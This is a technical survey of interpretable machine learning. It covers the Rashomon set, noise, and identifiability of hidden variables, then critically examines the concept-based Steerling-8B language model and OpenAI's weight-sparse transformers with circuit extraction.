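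Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that simple models aren't a random sample of complex ones, so they also prove a theorem that doesn't rely on random sampling. It assumes that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple neighbour, whose predictions differ from its own by at most a small distance δ, and that small changes in predictions cause only small changes in error. If the set is filled with non-overlapping balls of radius δ, the centre of each ball has a simple neighbour inside that ball, so there are at least as many simple models as balls. A larger set has room for more balls. Decision trees fit the first assumption fairly well, because shallow trees can often approximate deeper ones.

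This theorem depends mainly on the assumption about neighbours. If every good model has a simple neighbour, then the best model has one too, so a simple model of nearly the same accuracy exists however small the set of good models is. A large set gives users more models to choose from. Rudin and colleagues describe a program, TreeFARMS, that finds all the good sparse trees for a dataset, and they show the 1,365 best for the COMPAS data. A user can search such a collection for a tree that is also fair by some definition or agrees with expert knowledge.

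Semenova, Rudin and Parr tested their ideas on 38 classification datasets, most of which have 15 to 25 variables. They estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees with seven levels, with θ set to five percentage points, and compared this ratio with the performance of five algorithms, from logistic regression to random forests. Wherever the ratio was large, the five algorithms performed within about five points of each other, and the simple ones generalized to new data. Even the large ratios were only about 10⁻³⁷ percent. The algorithms also performed alike on some datasets with small ratios, so similar performance is a less reliable sign of a large ratio. It is easy to check and hints that a search for a simple model is worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that the search will succeed.

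### The role of noise

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute the existence of so many good models partly to randomness in the outcomes. For example, whether someone released from prison commits another crime may depend on whether they find a job, which nobody knows at the time of release. Published estimates of the share of wrong or random labels in real datasets range from 8 to 38.5 percent.

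Noise makes a model's measured error less reliable. If a model is wrong in 10 percent of cases and a fifth of the labels flip at random, it appears wrong in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26 percent of cases. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result is e(1 − e), where e is the error rate, so it rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. This makes a flexible model more likely to fit accidents of the training sample and then do worse on new data. When analysts notice this, they switch to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees. A larger share of the models in that class is good, because the number of bad models grows faster than the number of good ones as complexity increases.

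Semenova and colleagues found this last pattern in 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. When they added noise to four datasets, the gap between training and test error widened, and the usual method for choosing a tree's depth selected shallower trees. The argument explains why simple models predict about as well as complex ones in medicine, lending and criminal justice. But it also depends on the amount of data. In their bound on the gap between training and test error, the variance is divided by the number of training cases. With enough data, a flexible model can learn complicated patterns despite the noise, if such patterns exist.

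### Why this gives little help with language or images

The evidence so far comes almost entirely from tabular data. Chen and colleagues point out that each of FICO's 23 variables is interpretable on its own, so the algorithm doesn't have to construct a representation, and that most algorithms perform about equally well on such data. The brightness of one pixel has no comparable meaning. An additive model of a photograph would score each pixel separately, so the total would change if a dog in the photograph moved slightly to the left. A rule list could work with inputs such as "has floppy ears", but computing those inputs from pixels is most of the task.

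For the same reason, the assumption about simple neighbours becomes implausible. A good image classifier probably has no small tree over pixels near it. Semenova, Rudin and Parr warn that their seven-level trees may be unsuitable for estimating the Rashomon set on image data. Their 38 datasets include one image task, distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones, but that task is too easy to be much evidence about photographs.

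Noise also helps simple models less on images and text. People rarely disagree about whether a photograph shows a dog. The next word of a text is often uncertain, but language models train on so much text that this uncertainty alone is unlikely to make a simple model competitive. Noise doesn't help with making a simplified copy of a particular network either, because the network's outputs contain no random labels. So a readable model for images or text usually needs a large component that turns the raw input into variables, and those variables may not be the intended ones.

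### When data cannot determine the variables

Suppose that two hidden factors determine what a ball looks like in a set of pictures, its size z₁ and its brightness z₂. They are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Researchers see only the pictures and train a model to recover the factors. The model might find these instead:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2, u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

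These variables are also independent and follow the same bell curves. If the way of drawing the ball is adjusted to match, they generate the same pictures equally often, so no number of pictures can show which pair is correct. But raising u₁ makes the ball both larger and brighter, so anyone who labels u₁ "size" because large balls activate it will wrongly expect that changing it affects only the ball's size.

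Hidden variables are identifiable if the data, together with stated assumptions, rule out such alternatives. Any two models that satisfy the assumptions and fit the data equally well must then have the same variables, up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling. Statisticians know the problem from factor analysis, where a continuum of rotations of the factors all fit equally well, as the statistician Veronika Ročková describes in Robinson's article *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?* (2026). She and Edward George developed an algorithm that rotates the factors during training until most links between factors and observed variables are close to zero. This selects a readable solution, but it is the true one only if the real links are also sparse.

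Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem is general. A representation is disentangled if changing one real factor changes only one learned variable. For any two or more independent hidden variables with a joint density, infinitely many transformations preserve their distribution while making every new variable depend on every old one. The result doesn't require the bell curves in the example, because one can convert other variables to bell curves, rotate them and convert them back. An algorithm therefore cannot tell a disentangled model from an entangled one without labels or further assumptions.

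Algorithms might still succeed in practice despite the theorem, perhaps because real data have helpful structure. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, each with an encoder that compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from them. They tested six variants designed to keep the numbers independent, varying the strength of this constraint across six levels and using 50 random starting points for each. They trained the models on seven datasets of mostly artificial images whose true factors were known.

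The choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59 percent, and the rest came from the random start. A lucky run with poor settings often beat an unlucky run with good ones. The researchers found no reliable way to recognise the good runs without labels. When they took settings that had done well on one dataset and measure and used them for a different dataset and measure, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one 54.9 percent of the time, little better than chance.

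These experiments don't rule out better methods, since Locatello and colleagues fixed the settings in advance and tried only six variants. But the images were simple, and researchers had the true factors for scoring, which they would lack for photographs or text. Even the scoring is somewhat uncertain, because different measures do not always agree on which models are disentangled, according to a longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020).

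### Assumptions that restore identifiability

One remedy is to observe something else alongside the data, such as a class label or the time of a recording. Khemakhem and colleagues built this into a variational autoencoder in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), where ICA, independent component analysis, means recovering independent sources from a mixture. They assume that the hidden variables are independent once the label is known, and that their distribution changes sufficiently from one label to another.

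The ball example shows why labels help. Suppose that size has a variance of 4 and brightness a variance of 1 in daytime pictures, and the reverse at night. The covariance of u₁ and u₂ is half the difference between the two variances, so it is 1.5 by day and −1.5 at night. The mixed variables are therefore not independent given the label, and the assumption excludes them. With daytime pictures alone, one could make the covariance zero by rescaling the factors to equal variance before mixing them, but the same rescaling would not make it zero at night.

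How much this guarantees depends on the conditions. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) summarises results showing that the hidden variables can be recovered up to a linear transformation. This rules out curved distortions but still allows the mixture of size and brightness. Under stronger conditions, the recovered variables can differ from the true ones only in their order and in separate changes to each variable. The difference matters to someone who reads the model one variable at a time, because after a linear transformation a weighted sum of the variables can still recover size, but there may be no single variable that represents it.

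Real data can sometimes meet the assumption about labels. Videos and sensor recordings have a time order, and laboratory experiments come with a record of what the experimenter changed. Robinson describes work on Perturb-seq, a genetic dataset in which scientists switch individual genes on or off in single cells and measure the activity of the others. Jesús de la Fuente and colleagues used it to train a model that links each intervention to a hidden factor. The assumption is less plausible for ordinary text. A document's topic could serve as the label, but the author's mood, vocabulary and opinions are probably still related among documents on the same topic.

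Restricting the form of the model can also remove the need for labels. In *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022), Kivva, Rajendran, Ravikumar and Aragam assume that the hidden variables fall into clusters, each shaped like a multidimensional bell curve, and that the decoder is built from linear pieces, as networks with ReLU neurons are. Nobody needs to know which cluster a data point belongs to. They prove that the hidden variables can be recovered up to an affine transformation (a linear transformation plus a shift) and, under additional conditions, up to reordering and rescaling.

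The result is consistent with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which allows arbitrary models. Clusters give the hidden space a shape that most transformations would distort, so they partly replace the labels used before. Many real datasets do seem to have clusters, such as kinds of object or kinds of cell. But a network with the right form can fit photographs well even if the process that produced them doesn't have that form, and then the result doesn't apply to the variables the network finds. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the assumptions hold.

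Interpretability may not require recovering every hidden variable. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024), Rajendran and colleagues prove identifiability only for the concepts someone wants. They define a concept as an affine subspace of an underlying representation. In three dimensions, for example, the points whose first coordinate equals 2 form a plane, which could stand for a certain degree of positive sentiment. The other two coordinates can vary freely, and the theorem need not establish what they mean.

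This requires less of the data, since a researcher needs suitable variation only in the chosen concepts. The main assumption is that these concepts are linear. In support, Rajendran and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the sentiment of a sentence linearly, along with similar findings in other domains. But a new concept, such as deception, may not be linear even if many others are. The guarantee also covers only the chosen concepts, so it cannot reveal an important variable that nobody thought to include.

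*Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) addresses the next problem, how to attach human names to variables that a model has already recovered. Its main setting assumes that the learned variables match the true causal variables up to reordering and a separate transformation of each one, and that the human concepts do too. The method then has to match each variable to a concept and fit one regression per pair. An extension allows a concept to depend on a group of variables. If the assumption holds, this is much easier than learning concepts from raw data, but identifying the causal variables is the difficult part, and the method assumes that this has already been done perfectly. Many human concepts may also not match any causal variable or small group of them. "Creditworthy", for instance, summarises a lender's judgement about many causes.

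Researchers have also begun to apply these ideas to existing large networks. Bryon Aragam, who co-authored the 2022 result, told Robinson that interpretability can be built into a network of any size. He and his colleagues attach a small "context module" to the part of a trained model that generates output. The module translates the model's hidden factors into a handful of adjustable concepts. Aragam's standard is that a control for colour should change only colour. This is a good test because it intervenes on the model. Passing it would show that the modified model has a usable control for colour, though the original model may have handled colour differently.

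Robinson also describes an earlier method by Aragam and others that penalises a network for learning causal loops, such as fire predicting an alarm while the alarm predicts fire. The penalty forces the network to keep only one direction, but that direction may be wrong, because "alarms cause fires" contains no loop either. Settling the direction requires further assumptions or an intervention, such as setting off the alarm and checking whether a fire starts.

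### What the rule in a readable model reveals

One accurate model of FICO's data may reveal little about another. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one variable at a time and measured how much each model's loss increased. The table gives their results for three variables: the external risk estimate, the number of credit inquiries in the last six months, and revolving debt as a share of the credit limit.

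| Model | Accuracy | Risk estimate | Recent inquiries | Revolving debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | +18% | +1% | +3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | +15% | +1% | +12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | +1% | +8% | 0% |

The two-layer model's predictions hardly depend on revolving debt, but logistic regression relies on it more than on the other two variables. Someone who studied only the two-layer model and assumed the same of logistic regression would be badly wrong. Within the two-layer model, the points a variable adds to its subscale may not show how much it affects the final prediction. The external risk estimate can add 1.799 points within its subscale, yet scrambling its values has little effect, presumably because the second layer gives that subscale little weight.

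None of the four models establishes why people default. In the two-layer model, a reader can work out exactly how the score would change if a person had fewer recent credit inquiries. But people may apply for credit because they are already short of money. Persuading them to apply less often would then improve their scores without making them more likely to repay.

With identifiability, any two models that satisfied the same assumptions and fitted the data perfectly would have matching hidden variables. If the assumptions were also true of the world, these variables would match the factors that generated the data. The two models could still combine the variables in different steps, as the two programs for 17 × 6 did with the same pair of inputs.

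## Language models that predict through named concepts

Another way to give a model's variables known meanings is to label the training examples with the concepts that the variables should represent. Koh and colleagues did this in 2020 with the concept bottleneck model. One function turns the input x into a list of concept scores c, and another predicts the label y from those scores alone:

x → c = φ(x) → y = ψ(c)

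Training uses a concept loss, which penalises differences between φ(x) and the labelled concepts, and a prediction loss, which penalises wrong values of y. For example, a model that identifies birds might first estimate whether the beak is hooked and the wings are black, and then add up weights for these answers to predict the species. If it gets the species wrong because it classified a hooked beak as straight, a person can correct that concept and see what the model would have predicted.

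A fixed list of concepts rarely covers everything that matters in an input, which seriously limits a model that has to write text. In 2024, Aya Ismail and others therefore added unnamed variables alongside the named ones and penalised overlap between the two groups. Ismail co-founded Guide Labs, which has built the same idea into Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes the model in detail.

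All the results on Steerling in this section are the company's own. One language model, Mistral Small 3.1, tagged the text the concepts came from, named the concepts and acted as judge in most of the evaluations. If Mistral tagged or named a concept wrongly, it may therefore have scored the same mistake as correct.

### Where the names come from

A narrow task needs few concepts. For *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT to define concepts for datasets of film reviews, Yelp reviews and news articles. The news concepts include world, sport, business and technology. People can check such a list item by item, but it would be of little use for a general language model, which also has to continue computer code and mathematical proofs. The Steerling team wanted a list that covered all these kinds of text, so they gave up on checking every item by hand.

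The team started with 6.6 million documents, split into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 tokens (256 for mathematics and code). It then used Mistral to write 10 to 15 tags for each chunk, such as "fishing techniques" or "lighthearted", which produced about 14 million different tags. An algorithm grouped these into 80,000 clusters of tags with similar meanings. The team discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, used Mistral to name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 entries. Nearly all are topics, and about 80 describe tone.

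The team then trained a smaller model to assign these concepts and ran it over the full training corpus of 11 billion chunks, so most of the labels are its predictions. On held-out chunks, Mistral rated how strongly each assigned concept was present, from 1 to 5. The average was 2.94, where 3 means "moderately present". The labels are also incomplete, because nobody recorded which concepts a chunk lacks. But the concept loss treats a missing label as an absent concept, so training can penalise the model for a correct detection.

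### From the hidden state to the next token

Steerling's backbone is a transformer with 32 layers. Unlike most language models, it is a diffusion model. It learns to restore randomly masked tokens in text, and it writes in blocks of 64 tokens, filling in the tokens within each block in any order. Training with masks also helps explain outputs, because one can test how much a word in the prompt matters by replacing it with the mask, which the model saw often in training.

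An ordinary transformer sends its final hidden state h, here a list of 4,096 numbers, directly to the output head, which computes a score for every possible token. Steerling first describes h in terms of concepts. A small network computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each named concept, and another does the same for 101,196 unnamed ones. Each concept also has a learned direction, which is again a list of 4,096 numbers. Multiplying the directions by their activations and adding them up gives a named part k̂ and an unnamed part û, and the residual ε is whatever remains:

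k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ, û = Σ uⱼUⱼ, ε = h − k̂ − û

In the final model, only the 32 most active named concepts and the 128 most active unnamed ones count for any token. Since the output head is linear, with one weight vector W for each token y, the score splits into separate terms:

score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W) + ε · W

Suppose the model is continuing a tenant's complaint about a withheld deposit. The token "attorney" has a score of 2.7, with 1.8 from a concept for landlord and tenant law, 0.6 from one for legal advice, 0.3 from the residual and nothing from unnamed concepts. The two named concepts contribute 2.4 / 2.7, or 89 percent, of the score. Removing the first concept lowers the score to 0.9. Because the model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, this removal divides the odds of "attorney" against an unaffected token by e¹·⁸, or about six.

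Training combines four losses. The first is the usual loss for predicting tokens. Concept labels cover whole chunks and don't identify which tokens express the concept, so the concept loss uses the probability that the concept occurs at least once in the chunk, 1 − Π(1 − kₜ), where kₜ is the concept's activation at token t. For example, if three tokens have activations of 0.5 and the rest have 0, the probability is 0.875. A reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to represent the part of h that the labelled concepts don't capture, and an independence loss penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts.

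### A bottleneck with a way around it

By definition, k̂ + û + ε equals h. Unless someone edits a concept, the output head of the finished model therefore receives the same input as in an ordinary transformer, and deleting the concept module would not change any prediction. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) gives equations for an earlier version with no residual, in which every prediction had to go through the concepts. Steerling keeps the residual because the team found that small models trained without it were clearly worse. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation out of four, where guessing gives 25 percent, a model with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone levelled off at about 31 percent without the residual and reached 36 percent with it.

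A researcher could split any network's scores into an exact sum of this kind by fitting a sparse autoencoder to the network and adding the autoencoder's error back in as a residual. Steerling differs because its losses push the backbone towards producing an h that the concepts describe well. Training also randomly drops the residual, at a rate of 10 percent at first and 30 percent later, so that the model can't depend on it too heavily.

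The team measures how much of a prediction comes from concepts rather than the residual. Their measure, concept contribution, adds the absolute sizes of the named and unnamed concept parts of a score and divides by the total absolute size of all three parts, including the residual. It averages 87.6 percent for the final model. Guide Labs reported over 84 percent in its release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), and said that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This suggests that the trained model doesn't rely mainly on the residual, even though a residual seems to help during training.

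But both results include the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one, so they don't show how much of a prediction comes from concepts people can read. Using absolute sizes can also overstate the concepts' share. If the named part adds 5 points, the unnamed part subtracts 3 and the residual adds 0.7, the score is again 2.7. Concept contribution is then 92 percent, although the two concept parts supply 2.0 of the 2.7 points, or 74 percent. A more informative test would remove the unnamed concepts together with the residual and measure how well the model still predicts.

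### Five conditions

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines inherent interpretability by five conditions. Nativeness requires the variables in an explanation to be part of the computation that produces the output. Agreement requires the explanation to predict, within a stated tolerance, how much an intervention will change the score. Validity restricts these interventions to kinds that training has prepared the model for. Interpretation requires an accurate human description of each variable. Coverage requires the variables to account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the unexplained remainder to be reported.

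The team add that inherent interpretability "does not mean total mechanistic transparency". They guarantee answers to particular questions, such as which concepts raised a token's score, but do not claim to explain every neuron or attention head.

Steerling satisfies agreement exactly if someone changes a concept's activation just before the output head and holds the residual fixed, as in the "attorney" example. Otherwise, the residual would absorb the change and the score would stay the same. The effects of editing an earlier layer are less predictable because they pass through further attention blocks and neurons. The interpretation condition is harder to establish than the others because it concerns what a variable means, which no property of the architecture can guarantee.

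A list of concept contributions meets three of the four criteria for mechanistic explanation, since it is about the model itself, makes falsifiable predictions, and refers to real quantities inside the network, whether or not their names are right. The same gap appears under the fourth criterion, because the list is causal-mechanistic only for the last step. Suppose the model completes "17 × 6 =" with 102. The decomposition might show that a concept for arithmetic raised the scores of all numbers, which wouldn't explain why 102 scored higher than 112. Any multiplication would happen in the 32 layers before the concept module, and a concept list made up mostly of topics has no names for intermediate results like 60 and 42.

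Ismail and colleagues use integrated gradients to trace a concept's activation back to tokens in the prompt. The method changes a token's embedding in small steps from the mask embedding to its actual value and averages how strongly the concept's activation responds. It can indicate that "landlord" and "deposit" activated the legal concept, but like a saliency map, it doesn't show how the network got from those words to the concept.

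The company also offers to trace outputs to training data by searching for chunks with similar representations. The technical report explicitly makes no claim that these chunks influenced the output.

### What a label leaves out

A variable's name can be misleading even when the decomposition shows its contribution exactly. Researchers call this concept leakage. In the Steerling team's example, a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender.

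For example, suppose that the variable's direction adds 2 points per unit of activation to "he" and 1 point to "she", and that the activation is 0.9 in texts about male athletes and 0.6 in texts about female athletes. Both values are high enough to count as detecting sports, so the concept loss does little to prevent the difference. But the variable adds 0.9 points more to "he" than to "she" in texts about male athletes, and only 0.6 more in texts about female athletes. Removing "sports" to keep a chatbot off the subject would also change its choice of pronouns. The decomposition would give the correct size of this change but attribute it to sports. Nativeness, agreement and validity can all hold in such a case while interpretation fails.

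Leakage arises because the token loss rewards any information that helps with prediction, even if it doesn't match the concept the variable is named after. Koh and colleagues countered it by training the part that predicts the label on the true concepts instead of the predicted ones. The Steerling team also replace the predicted named concepts with the labelled ones, always doing so early in training and gradually reducing the rate to 50 percent.

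The team also tested reducing the rate to zero in small models. Capability was unaffected, but the names fitted worse. Mistral rated from 1 to 5 how well each concept's name fitted the tokens that its direction promotes most. The average levelled off near 2.6, compared with about 3.7 when the rate stayed at 50 percent. So the variables' meanings seem to drift from their names if the model relies on its own activations too soon. Steerling eventually had to rely on its own activations too, since no labels exist when it writes new text. The team made this change in a later training stage, and the average fit stayed about the same, at 3.77, so meanings learned early may be fairly stable.

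Steerling multiplies every concept activation by fixed weights and adds the result to the score, so anyone can see when a concept contributes nothing to a token. This answers the objection that a model trained to produce concept labels may learn to detect concepts convincingly while its decisions depend on something else. That would be a serious problem for a classifier attached to the side of a network.

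The linear path thus resolves the causal part of the objection, but it doesn't establish what the label means. A label only indicates that a topic occurs somewhere in a passage, and many different variables could match it about equally well. This is a weaker form of the identifiability problem from the previous section.

### Evidence that the names fit

Guide Labs reports that Steerling detects named concepts in held-out text with an AUC of 96.2 percent. Given a random passage with a concept and another without it, the concept's activation is higher on the first 96.2 percent of the time. The result is strong, but if the correct answers come from the same automatic labelling as the training data, it shows agreement with the labelling model more than with people.

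The company also ran a human study in two phases. Nine annotators saw only lists of typical words for 100 concepts from different fields. The team ranked these words by lift, which is a word's frequency in passages with the concept divided by its frequency in all passages. If "landlord" is one word in 500 in the concept's passages and one in 50,000 overall, its lift is 100. The annotators suggested a name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether it formed a recognisable concept. Of their ratings, 55 percent were 4 or 5, 27 percent were 3, and 17 percent were 1 or 2.

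In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well several names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 and other annotators' names averaged 3.50. Wrong names scored lower, averaging 2.72 for names of concepts with similar embeddings and 2.08 for names from nearby places in a library classification. So Mistral is apparently good at naming word lists, and people can distinguish its names from close alternatives.

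However, the study tested only the list of concepts. The words came from labelled text, and the annotators never saw what Steerling's variables respond to or how they affect its output. Mistral's ratings of the directions do concern Steerling itself, but they cover only the most favoured tokens.

A concept can also affect tokens that seem unrelated to its name. When the team tried to suppress a concept for academic and commercial publishing by subtracting its contribution, the scores of "ISBN" and "Penguin" fell, as intended, but those of "problem" and "breakpoint" rose, because the concept had been pushing them down. The team now subtract only positive contributions, which avoids this side effect, but a reader still couldn't tell from the name "publishing" that the concept affects words about debugging software.

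### Steering with named concepts

To steer Steerling towards a topic, a user adds the concept's direction to the hidden states at positions where the model hasn't generated a token yet, in every layer from a chosen one onwards. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested this with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. Mistral scored each text on how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it was written. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. The paper didn't compare steering with asking for the topic in the prompt.

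The team later made this comparison on 72 random concepts. For prompting, they put the concept's name and description before the prompt. Both scores run from 0 to 2, and their harmonic mean is low if either is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

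Steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the text was worse. Before further training, roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength, a problem the team associate with rarer concepts. They attribute both problems to the model never having encountered an added direction during its original training. These interventions therefore failed the team's own validity condition for that model.

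The team addressed this in mid-training, a run of 150 billion tokens after the main run of 1.2 trillion. In four brief phases, they added concept directions to the hidden states and rewarded the model for activating the matching concept and giving its typical words more probability. In a controlled comparison on a smaller run, these phases raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189 and barely changed the results on five ordinary benchmarks. The final model scored 1.148, about the same as prompting, although the prompting score comes from the model before mid-training.

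This extra training makes steering more useful for controlling the model but less useful as evidence about its mechanisms. If a model has been trained to produce legal words when a "landlord and tenant law" direction is added, successful steering shows that the training worked. The model may use the concept differently without steering. Removing a concept's contribution from an ordinary prediction, just before the output head, avoids this problem.

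### The cost in capability

The list of concepts stays the same length as models grow, so its share of the parameters shrinks. The concept module makes up about 89 percent of a model with a backbone of 10 million parameters, but only 4 percent of Steerling. A larger concern is that the losses might prevent the backbone from learning useful representations that don't fit the concepts.

To measure the cost, the company trained next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without a concept module. For every type, it set four computing budgets and trained four to six sizes of model at each budget. It then fitted a power law to the lowest loss L* achieved with each amount of computation C:

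L*(C) = a · C^α

For next-token models, the exponent α was −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them. For diffusion models, it was −0.053 without concepts and −0.072 with them. A more negative exponent means that loss falls faster as computation increases, so the concept models appear to catch up. The team caution that part of this is an artefact, because the long list of concepts handicaps the smallest models and makes later improvement look steeper. They conclude that named concepts impose a small penalty that doesn't grow with scale. Ismail and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from three sizes of each type of model. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was almost the same with and without concepts throughout training.

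The budgets for concept models in these comparisons run from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of 31, although the team describe their sweeps as covering three orders of magnitude of computation. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²² operations, almost 250 times the largest of these budgets. Its loss was 2.72, close to the 2.61 that the team predicted in their best extrapolation from the small models. This is good evidence that the loss of concept models scales predictably, but it doesn't show what loss an equally large model without concepts would have achieved.

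The team also extrapolated their interpretability measures, which improved with computation among the small models. Individual models varied a lot, and the fitted curves explained 50 to 73 percent of the variation.

| Measure | Forecast for Steerling | After main training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution | 91.9% | 85.1% | 87.6% |
| Fit between names and favoured tokens (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.77 |
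| Dependence between named and unnamed parts (lower is better) | 2.19 | 1.91 | 1.55 |

Steerling did somewhat worse than forecast on the first two measures and better on the third. Training a single model for longer didn't reliably improve these measures. During the main run, the fit between names and tokens peaked near 4 in the first third and then declined, and the dependence between named and unnamed parts rose sharply in the last third. The team attribute this rise to a schedule that hid more and more of the text, combined with less use of the labelled concepts. They had seen no sign of it in small test runs.

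Steerling averages 51.6 percent on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of roughly the same size average 57.8 percent, ranging from 48.2 for Llama 2 7B to 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B. They used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so some gap would be expected even if Steerling did not use concepts. LLaDA 8B, also a diffusion model, scored 61.8.

It is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the concepts, because other training choices also matter a great deal. Mid-training, which used more mathematics and code and hid less of the text, raised Steerling's average on a slightly different set of benchmarks from 32.1 to 42.4 percent. The best test would be to compare Steerling with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data and schedule. The paired small models suggest that the concepts reduce performance modestly, but this applies to a design that also has 101,196 unnamed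 concepts and a residual. A model that had to predict through its named concepts alone would probably lose much more performance, since removing just the residual clearly harmed the small models.

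## Transformers trained with mostly zero weights

Steerling's named concepts explain only the last step before the output. A weight-sparse transformer has no named concepts, but each part has few connections, so a person can sometimes trace a behaviour from the input tokens to the answer. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained such models on Python code and traced three behaviours by hand.

### Training with few connections

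The models resemble GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and learn to predict the next token. The main difference is that after each optimiser update, the training program keeps the entries of each weight matrix that are furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix contained the weights 0.9, −0.4, 0.05 and −0.02 and half of them could stay, the last two would become zero. Every matrix keeps the same share of its entries. The rule also applies to the token embeddings and the constants that neurons add to their sums.

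This share starts at 100 percent and falls steadily over the first half of training, ending at about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The optimiser still computes updates for the weights at zero, so a lost connection can return, but only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest weight kept. This makes early choices of connections hard to undo once the limit is tight, which may be why training works better when the limit tightens gradually. Gao and colleagues suspect that their method still doesn't search the possible patterns of connections very efficiently.

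The models also have mildly sparse activations. At several points inside each block, they keep only the quarter of the values furthest from zero and set the rest to zero. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but too much made it worse. The models include one dense component, a table of how likely each token is to follow the one before it. Its meaning is obvious, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store these frequencies.

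Sparse weights discourage superposition because they leave neurons with few nonzero weights for reading a concept. If a concept is spread over 50 coordinates of the residual stream, which Gao and colleagues call channels, a neuron needs 50 nonzero weights to read all of it. In a model with 5,000 channels and one nonzero weight in 1,000, the average neuron has about five. The model therefore does better when a concept has one or a few channels of its own.

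Activations can be sparse while the connections between features remain dense, as when a sparse autoencoder describes each activation vector with a few features. Some of those connections may be interference weights, which are side effects of storing features in overlapping directions. In *The Difference Between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity*, Leo Gao argues that sparse weights are a straightforward way to guarantee that a model has no interference weights. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) instead kept the weights dense and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer fire at a time. A median of 12 neurons was then enough to reproduce a single prediction.

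### Cutting out a circuit

Even a sparse model has too many connections to read one by one, so Gao and colleagues looked for the part responsible for a given behaviour. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. One task is to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to tell whether a variable holds a set or a string from the line where it first appears. A third is to choose the word "in" or a colon depending on whether a loop begins with "for" or "while".

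A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, one entry of an attention head's query, key or value, or a point where a block reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The smallest circuit in a neuron layer has one neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one, so it has three nodes and two edges. These nodes are much finer-grained than those in earlier circuit research, which often treated a whole attention head as a single node.

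To find the smallest sufficient circuit, the researchers give each node i a number τᵢ that acts as a switch:

xᵢ stays as it is if τᵢ > 0, and becomes its average x̄ᵢ otherwise

The average comes from the model's general training data, and the same switches apply to every token of every example. A second round of training then adjusts only the switches, with the model's weights fixed, to minimise

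task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept)

Moving τ from 0.3 to 0.2 doesn't change the switch's output, so the optimiser has no slope to follow. The program therefore computes gradients as if the switch were a smooth curve. After optimisation, it searches for the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the correct token. This method finds much smaller circuits than ranking the nodes by their estimated effect and keeping the top ones.

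Other researchers evaluate circuits with two scores. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), the faithfulness of a circuit C in a model M is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is some measure of performance and ∅ is the model with every node at its average. If the full model scores 5, the fully ablated model 1 and the circuit alone 4.6, faithfulness is 0.9. The second score, completeness, measures how much of the ability remains when one removes the circuit and leaves everything else. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. These scores correspond to testing whether a circuit is sufficient and whether it is necessary.

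### Closing a string

Gao and colleagues worked out the circuit for quotation marks in full. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

In the first step, two neurons in the earliest neuron layer respond to the token that opens the string. One is positive for both single and double quotation marks, so it detects a quotation mark of either type. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so it distinguishes the two types. Each neuron writes its result to a separate residual channel.

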